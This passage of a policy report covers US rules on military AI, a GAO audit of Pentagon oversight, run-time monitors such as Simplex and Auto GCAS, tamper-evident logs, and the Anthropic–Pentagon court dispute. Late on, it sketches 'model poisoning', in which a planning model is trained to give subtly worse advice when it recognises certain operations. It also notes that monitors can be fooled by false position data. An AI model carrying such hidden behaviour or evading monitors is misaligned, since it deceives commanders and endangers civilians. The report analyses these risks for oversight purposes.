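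The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by 3 September 2026. It had apparently not been published by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, has changed. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could let officials close gaps, such as the one for targeting aids, or loosen safeguards that delay favoured projects.

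The last revision, in 2023, changed little. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and the Arms Control Association found the text remarkably similar to the original. The Pentagon added its AI ethics principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but kept the same standard of human judgement, which it still did not define.

### What Britain and NATO require

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. In October 2021, NATO's members agreed six principles of responsible use in their first AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

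| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | NATO's principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI throughout British defence | AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying |
| Who decides | Three senior officials, twice, for non-exempt autonomous weapons | Each defence organisation, which must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI | Each member state |
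| Testing | In realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and again after changes | Throughout the system's life | Within defined uses, through NATO or national procedures |
| Human role | "Appropriate" human judgement over force | "Context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons, under the 2022 policy | Appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch a system off |
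| Force | Binding inside the Pentagon, but open to waiver | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence | A political commitment |

The British rules cover more than the American ones. Software that ranks people as possible targets would come under Britain's JSP 936 but probably not under the American Directive 3000.09. The American directive is stricter about who must sign, because it names three officials who are unlikely to be running the project. NATO's principles give members a common vocabulary, but a member that ignores them faces no penalty. In 2022 the alliance set up a review board to turn the principles into a certification standard, which would give buyers more definite requirements to check.

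All three can require testing without specifying how often a system may be wrong. They leave the pass mark to officials, who can accept weak results under pressure without breaking any of the three.

### The audit of October 2026

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon has carried out its "Responsible AI" programme, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee requested the audit in 2024. The programme rests on the 2020 ethics principles and on a 2022 plan, the Pathway, which set out 64 lines of effort for developing the necessary tools, procedures and staff. The Pathway's stated aim was to speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy, which is the argument from trust in the Pentagon's own words. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pathway, so gaps in the plan can also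 weaken weapons reviews.

In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway appeared, the Chief Digital and AI Office listed 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete, so the other 35 were apparently finished. The count is a crude measure of progress, since one line could be naming a responsible official and another building a reliable test method.

The office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts, which were to include an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. In August 2025 the Pentagon had put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office, whose chief had until then reported directly to the deputy secretary.

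The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon said they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter that defines its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

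GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025: the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had begun to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the programme's basic tenets, and four said that their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment.

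Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said the programme's tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. Evaluators who don't know what data a model was trained on will struggle to judge where it might fail.

GAO acknowledges that its ten cases cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026, a total that officials thought was too low. It looked mainly at staff, guidance and procedures, and did not measure how well the systems perform. Its findings show that some of the people responsible could not say how they would determine whether a system is unsafe, but not that any particular system is.

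GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations about coordination and the AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations by email, but GAO lists no completion date for either. GAO had earlier asked the department for a timeline for defining who belongs to its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open in September 2025, with no new information from the Pentagon.

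### Fewer testers and new duties

The Pentagon has also cut the office that judges tests independently. Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to be the only judges of the weapons they were buying. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

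The services still run their own tests after the cut. But under Directive 3000.09 the director's office sets standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of the largest programmes, and decides what to test again after a change. The cut does little to help Hegseth, because half the staff must now either take longer over this work, which delays good weapons, or do it less carefully, which may let bad ones through.

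Congress has meanwhile asked for more evaluation. According to *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the Pentagon's new duties include forming a team from different offices to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and checks against the ethics principles. The framework applies to models whether or not they are part of a weapon, so it could bring the scrutiny of targeting aids closer to that of weapons.

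The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to the Institute for Law & AI, its senior officials are to set policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including any future system with general human-level abilities. Another provision stops the secretary from abolishing certain cyber "red teams" unless he first sends Congress a certification. These teams attack American systems during operational tests to find weaknesses.

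The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09. Notice does not give Congress a veto, but it makes a waiver harder to hide. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this duty because it is in a statute. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have to report a decision by the board to set the directive aside, since that might not count as a waiver under the directive.

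NSPM-11 gave the secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress funds it. With these methods and a range, the Pentagon could test faster without lowering its standards, but only if it employs enough testers.

### Has review stopped useful weapons?

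The weight of the advocates' warning about deadly delay depends on how long the reviews take and which weapons they have held up. There appears to be no public figure for how long a review under Directive 3000.09 takes, and no documented case of one stopping a useful weapon. NSPM-11 says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but gives no example.

Secrecy explains part of this. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Reviews may therefore have caused serious delays that outsiders never heard about, and some companies may have dropped good ideas because they expected a long wait. But secrecy also hides any dangerous weapon that a review caught in time, so supporters of proof cannot cite its successes either.

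Better evidence of delay comes from approvals other than the directive's senior reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on an attempt to reform the Pentagon's "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. An operator-supervised gun that defends a base against a drone swarm is normally exempt from the senior reviews, so abolishing them would not get it to the base any sooner.

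Ukraine's fast route to NATO stock-number certification shows that approval can be quick without being skipped. Certifying a part is much simpler than testing an autonomous weapon, but the example suggests that some of the usual wait is queueing and paperwork. Cutting that part of the wait would save the lives Hegseth is worried about and keep the tests that could save others.

The notices to Congress may provide the first real evidence about the reviews. If commanders often ask for urgent waivers, the reviews are probably too slow for war. If they rarely ask, either the reviews cause little delay or the Pentagon is sending few autonomous weapons through them.

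## The case for limits built outside the model

Many engineers would rather not make safety depend on a learned model. Since nobody can fully verify such a model, they surround it with simpler parts that people can verify, such as a speed limiter, a geographical fence or a lock that needs a code. The model will still make mistakes, but these parts limit the harm. A military force could then change its models quickly and reserve its strictest verification for the surrounding parts, which rarely change.

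Testing alone cannot give engineers the highest levels of confidence in a system. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers therefore have to reason from the design, but they can infer little from a model's billions of weights.

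### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance applies this idea to machines that move. Suppose an army has an uncrewed supply truck with a learned driving model. Many times a second, the truck's computers go through four steps:

1. The complex controller, here the learned model, proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. A monitor measures the truck's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
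3. A switching rule works out whether the truck could still stop in time if it obeyed the command for one more moment and then braked.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a simple, verified backup controller takes over and brakes.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. The airliner has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. For example, a program that can only brake is an adequate backup for a supply truck, even though it could not make a delivery.

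The monitor works the same way whatever model is driving, so engineers can replace the model without verifying the monitor and backup again. This would help a force that wants a new model every month. Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the model. If the model is poor, the backup might stop the truck so often that it stays safe but never arrives.

### Where the truck must brake

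The backup has to act before the truck breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can save it. The switching rule must keep the truck out of such positions, so it needs the distance in which the truck can stop:

d = vτ + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, and a the rate at which they slow the truck. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the truck travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 50 before it stops. So the backup must take over at least 60 metres from the obstacle.

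This guarantee holds only if the numbers in it are correct. If mud halves the truck's deceleration to 2 m/s², the truck needs 110 metres to stop. If the backup still took over at 60 metres, the truck would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. Engineers could set the boundary at 110 metres for all conditions, but on dry ground the truck would brake 50 metres too early and might barely move through a town.

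The truck also has to detect the obstacle. If a second learned model does this, its errors undermine the guarantee. Radar can measure the distance to a wall without machine learning, but it may not distinguish a bush from a boulder. Researchers are working on the problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, extends the architecture from control to perception.

Simple parts can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the backup and the switching rule run correctly. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, a jet drone that General Atomics builds to fly alongside US fighters, crashed shortly after take-off. The company traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). That is a basic flight-control task, so the error apparently lay outside the software that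 makes tactical decisions.

### A monitor that has saved pilots

The best-known military example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then took control and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

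The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it recovered now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The F-16 version always uses this manoeuvre. A path calculated for each emergency might be more efficient, but engineers could verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

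Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots on its undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Both counts come from developers, but the saves are fairly easy to believe, because a diving jet with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, Aviation Week reports.

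Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. To decide when it should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then set the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

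Auto GCAS supervises human pilots and protects them from the ground, a hazard that is fixed and not adversarial. A newer design, Guardrails, is meant to supervise learned controllers as well. It blends the proposed command with a safe one, giving the safe command more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, which avoids an abrupt switch between the two. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and area every time, even when the pilot tried to break them.

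A human flew the jet in all these tests, but the result should partly carry over to a learned controller, because Guardrails works from the aircraft's state and the proposed command, whatever the command's source. Still, fourteen scenarios is a small sample, and an enemy who feeds the aircraft a false position would be a harder test than a defiant pilot.

### Why "lawful target" is different

Engineers can prove that a monitor enforces a limit if they can write the limit as a formula about things the machine measures. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft at the same height, at positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), that must stay 30 metres apart:

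√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

A computer can insert the positions and check whether the result is below zero.

Nobody can write such a formula for a lawful target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, spare anyone who surrenders, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A man with a rifle may be a lawful target until he drops it and raises his hands. To enforce the law, a monitor would have to recognise the surrender, estimate how many people are in the house behind him, and judge how much his death would matter to the battle. Recognising a surrender would probably take another learned model, with the same kinds of error as the one it is supposed to check, and deciding what a death is worth is a moral judgement that no measurement can settle.

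Engineers can still build in cruder limits. They might allow a loitering munition to attack only once, within a marked area, during a set half-hour, and no closer than 500 metres to any hospital on a list. A monitor can check all of these limits, which would prevent some terrible errors if the list and the munition's navigation are right. They would not stop the munition from attacking a farmer on a tractor inside the marked area.

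Such limits help even less with targeting aids. If a system like Lavender gives an innocent person a high risk score, the error crosses no physical limit. A rule could block strikes on listed hospitals, but it could not check whether the score was correct.

Weapons may also lack a safe fallback. A truck can brake, and most offensive weapons can hold their fire. But if a ship's defensive gun holds its fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die.

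### Rules and fallbacks that the force owns

For software that advises people, designers can place limits between the model's answer and the decision. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design of this kind. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions;
- how the system divides tasks among models, fallbacks and reviewers;
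- which version of a model is in use;
- what restrictions apply;
- what the logs record;
- who gives final approval.

In their design, the state owns the software that handles all six, and commercial models are replaceable parts inside it.

Suppose a staff needs a route for a supply convoy. The system labels each incoming report with its source. A commercial model then proposes three routes in a fixed format. The state's own software rejects one because it crosses a minefield, an officer chooses between the other two, and a log records each step. If the supplier withdraws the model, the staff can connect another that uses the same format. The minefield rule still applies because it is in the state's software.

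Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental, and nobody appears to have tested the architecture. They present it as the public version of an "Energetic Paradigm" whose methods they keep secret, so outsiders cannot judge what those methods add. The public part mostly combines familiar engineering ideas and can be judged without the secret methods. Its main weakness is that the state needs engineers who can build and maintain the central software. Every unit and model would depend on that software, so it could become a new source of technical lock-in.

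There is better evidence that a force can make models replaceable. In February 2026 the US Air Force announced that two companies' autonomy software was working with a government-owned interface on two types of jet drone (*Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that one of the drones later switched from one company's software to another's during a flight. The published standards also keep this software separate from safety-critical flight systems, so an update should not affect whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The switch in flight shows that the interface works, but not that both programs fight equally well. A force also needs contracts that let it change software.

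Wei and Shu would never let a model's output trigger an attack directly. That limit suits a targeting aid but would prohibit autonomous weapons. Those need other limits, including a safe state for when they lose communications. A drone might circle until the link returns, fly home, or crash in an empty field. But if every drone flies home when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat the attack with a jammer. Ukraine has drones that finish an attack without a link, which carries the risk that operators can't call it off.

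A force also needs a way to work without machine learning. Wei and Shu point out that a system that shuts down when its model is unavailable may be safe but leaves the force with nothing to use. A planning staff could go back to maps and telephones, and a missile could fly to fixed coordinates. Staffs would need to practise this, for instance by switching the software off in some exercises, but Hegseth's review of funding for exercises that make little use of AI gives them a reason not to.

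### What an auditor can learn from a log

A useful log records the inputs, the model's version and recommendation, and what the human decided and when. It should also be tamper-evident, so that anyone who changes an entry leaves a trace. One common method gives each entry a hash, a short code that a fixed formula calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. The owner of the log could recalculate them all, so an outside body, such as an inspector general, needs regular copies of the latest hash. The method does not help if someone omits an event or records false data.

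Suppose a strike destroys a warehouse where families were sheltering. The log shows that the model gave an 83% probability that the building held ammunition, and that an officer approved the strike six seconds later. An auditor can establish that the satellite image was three weeks old and check whether anyone had cleared that version of the model for the region. If the force kept the weights and settings, the auditor can run the model again on the same image. The auditor can then remove the parked lorries from the image and run the model once more, which might show that the lorries caused the error.

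The auditor still cannot read the model's reasons from its weights, and any explanation the model wrote may not match how it reached its answer. The log does not show what the officer was thinking, so a six-second check may look careless even if the officer had studied the building for an hour beforehand. The log also lacks information the system never received, such as a neighbour's report that families had moved in.

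Some logs will hold less than this. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the force may have only the model's version name, not a copy it can run again. A small attack drone's records are lost when it hits its target, unless it transmits them first. An hour of video at five megabits per second is 2.25 gigabytes, which is a lot to send over a jammed radio link.

### Speed, weight and false alarms

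Limits outside the model also have military drawbacks. Human review takes time, which matters little for a supply plan but a great deal when a missile is seconds away. A monitor needs sensors and a computer, and on a small drone their weight means a smaller battery or less explosive. Hobbs and colleagues note that limits on size, weight and power can push designers towards simpler monitors. A simpler monitor usually needs wider safety margins, so it intervenes more often.

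False interventions can make users reject the whole system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. False alarms are hard to avoid when real danger is rare. Suppose a jet is about to crash on one flight in 10,000, and a monitor intervenes wrongly on one flight in 1,000. In 100,000 flights, it will prevent at most ten crashes and interrupt about 100 safe flights, so about ten in eleven interventions will be wrong. Auto GCAS succeeded partly because its designers kept false alarms very low.

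Mistaken refusals to attack are harder to prevent in battle, because an enemy can cause them on purpose. If a drone breaks off its attack whenever it detects a red cross, enemy soldiers can paint one on an ammunition truck. This would be a war crime, but the drone would still turn away.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces have resisted built-in controls before. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry on the runway. The United States responded with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission from higher authority. Early versions were simple combination locks. Later ones would disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

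The American military long resisted code locks on its nuclear weapons, because a lock that failed or a code that never arrived could leave a weapon useless when it was needed. Commanders eventually accepted them because locked weapons could be spread out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without the government losing control of them. Even so, the secretary of defence discovered in 1974 that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took two more years.

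Crews may also have had a lock that gave no protection. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the code for unlocking those missiles from their control centres was eight zeros, which every crew knew, but the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. Blair cites a 1973 manual with instructions to keep the code switches at zero. He also cites a history by the command in charge of the missiles, according to which it removed the code from the control centres in 1977 so that one member of each crew could sleep on duty. The history at least supports his claim that crews had previously had everything they needed to launch.

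In both cases, commanders accepted a stricter lock when it also gave them something they wanted, much as pilots accepted Auto GCAS because it rarely got in their way. But nuclear locks are only a partial guide to limits on AI. A permissive action link checks whether someone is authorized to use a weapon, not whether the target is the right one. It also protects weapons that a country hopes never to use, whereas Ukrainian crews launch drones every day, often through jamming that would block a code. Finally, the government alone controlled the nuclear codes, but when a force rents a commercial model, the supplier may be able to lock it too.

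## The dispute over who may restrict or switch off a military model

NSPM-11's definition of controllability leaves open who should be able to monitor and correct a system. When an army uses a company's model, both the army and the company may want to stop it, change it or limit what it does. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, fought over this in public and then in court.

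### What each side claims

The government argues that elected leaders and the law set the limits on military force. Congress passes the laws that bind the armed forces, the president commands them, and officers answer for what they do, while a software company's managers are unelected. If suppliers can add their own limits, a staff officer may have to check a contract before giving a lawful order, and a force with eight suppliers may have to remember eight sets of limits. Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

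The "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth ordered into AI contracts in January, puts this position into practice. The supplier agrees that the department may use its model for anything the law allows. The clause does not make an unlawful strike lawful, but under it the department's own lawyers will normally be the first to decide whether a doubtful use is lawful, often in secret.

Anthropic holds that a developer knows where its model is unreliable and may refuse by contract to supply it for some purposes. It refused to supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI creates possibilities that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might buy location records without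 a warrant, then use a model to reconstruct each person's movements.

Anthropic's expertise supports the first refusal much better than the second. The company has tested Claude and can describe its errors, but it has no special authority on what surveillance law should be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also presented both limits as matters of conscience, and a company needs no expertise to decline a sale on those grounds.

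The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore over who decides, not over a planned operation. The department had reason to fear that Anthropic would later add to its two limits, while Anthropic had reason to worry that a future secretary would have different intentions for Claude.

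### From negotiation to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

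That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for all military and civilian staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

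A second grievance arose from the operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

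On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

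The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred any firm that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic.

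Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

### One designation struck down, one in force

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged his use of each in a different court on 9 March. The narrower statute, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems, applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. Judge Lin suspended the designation under this statute on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She found that Congress had covert attacks in mind, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government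 had punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

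Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had deceit in mind, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

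The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The judges do disagree about the government's motive, which Lin concluded was to punish speech and the majority concluded was to respond to a refused contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending in early December, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

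### How long it takes to remove a model

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and it was gone from the Treasury's systems within about a week. The Department of War gave itself 180 days from early March to remove it, a period that ended at the start of September. The removal was evidently unfinished late that month, since Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeal ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. No completion date appears to be public.

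The delay reflects legal uncertainty as well as technical difficulty. Lin's injunction restored the pre-ban position under one statute, but the designation under the other stayed in force, so officials had mixed signals about how fast to move. In the summer, the government argued in court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Still, the department set its 180-day limit before any court had intervened, and that limit is six times as long as Hegseth's deadline for adopting a new model.

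The military meanwhile kept using Claude, including in the campaign against Iran. Anthropic pointed out that Hegseth was requiring it to keep supplying a product that he called a security risk. A military can reasonably consider its dependence on a product dangerous and still need time to end it. It is harder to explain why government officials also held talks with Anthropic in April about cooperating on Mythos, a newer model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it.

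In May the department went from one supplier to eight on its classified networks, which made it less dependent on any single company. But a staff that has built its targeting routines around one model still has to connect an approved alternative, test it on the same tasks and learn how its errors differ before it can switch.

Some software written with Claude may also remain in use after Claude itself is removed. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The department could still forbid this by other means.

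### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were pending. It says that no supplier may be able to disable a system, alter it or prevent its use without approval, and agencies must enforce this rule "through contractual clauses or other means".

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. An agency can terminate for default, if the supplier broke the agreement, or for convenience, which requires no fault. It can grant a waiver of up to one year where it needs the company for national security, for example during an operation or a test. The agency's head must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver could give a force time to replace a model safely, but agencies could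 also use it to put off the replacement.

It is unclear whether these rules forbid contractual limits like Anthropic's. The White House text does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", and a clause the supplier cannot technically enforce is hardly a capability to prevent use. But *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". Given the timing, officials will probably interpret it that way too.

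This could deprive the government of useful warnings. Suppose a supplier discovers that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers at night. It may hesitate to propose a limit if two such proposals could count as a pattern of conduct. The government could answer that the supplier is free to report the weakness and leave the decision to the commander, but that works only if the supplier believes the report will not count against it. A group of 38 people who work in AI told Lin's court that the treatment of Anthropic would discourage this kind of professional debate.

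### Stopping, changing and forbidding

A supplier might have the power to stop a model, change it through an update, or forbid a use. In his memorandum, Michael treated these three different powers as one danger, although Anthropic held them to very different degrees.

Once Anthropic has delivered Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model, or see what users ask. The government did not dispute this evidence, and its lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The risk of being cut off is much greater when a model runs on the supplier's own computers. The supplier could then cut off a military staff in the middle of an operation, and so could an intruder or a government that put pressure on the supplier. Officials on the inside can also abuse the power to shut a system down, for example to hide what it was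 doing. An auditor can check for remote control by disconnecting the system from the supplier, seeing whether it still works, and listing everyone who holds the credentials to shut it down.

Updates give a supplier more real power. Engineers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each change arrives as a newly trained model, which cloud companies and the department test before use. A dishonest supplier, or a spy on its staff, could train a planning model to give subtly worse advice whenever it recognises a certain kind of operation. The department's lawyers called this "model poisoning". A government could also misuse updates by ordering a version that no longer warns users about civilians near a target. An auditor can compare hashes to confirm that the model in service is the one testers approved, and can repeat earlier tests to see which answers have changed, but cannot prove that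 a model has no hidden behaviour.

The appeals court majority's argument is strongest here. A force that refuses an update is left with an ageing model. But every supplier poses the same risk. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. At the appeal hearing in May, two judges suggested that unpredictable technology and a lack of trust might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If so, the department needs a way to judge whether it can trust its other suppliers, preferably one that does not depend on their manner in negotiations.

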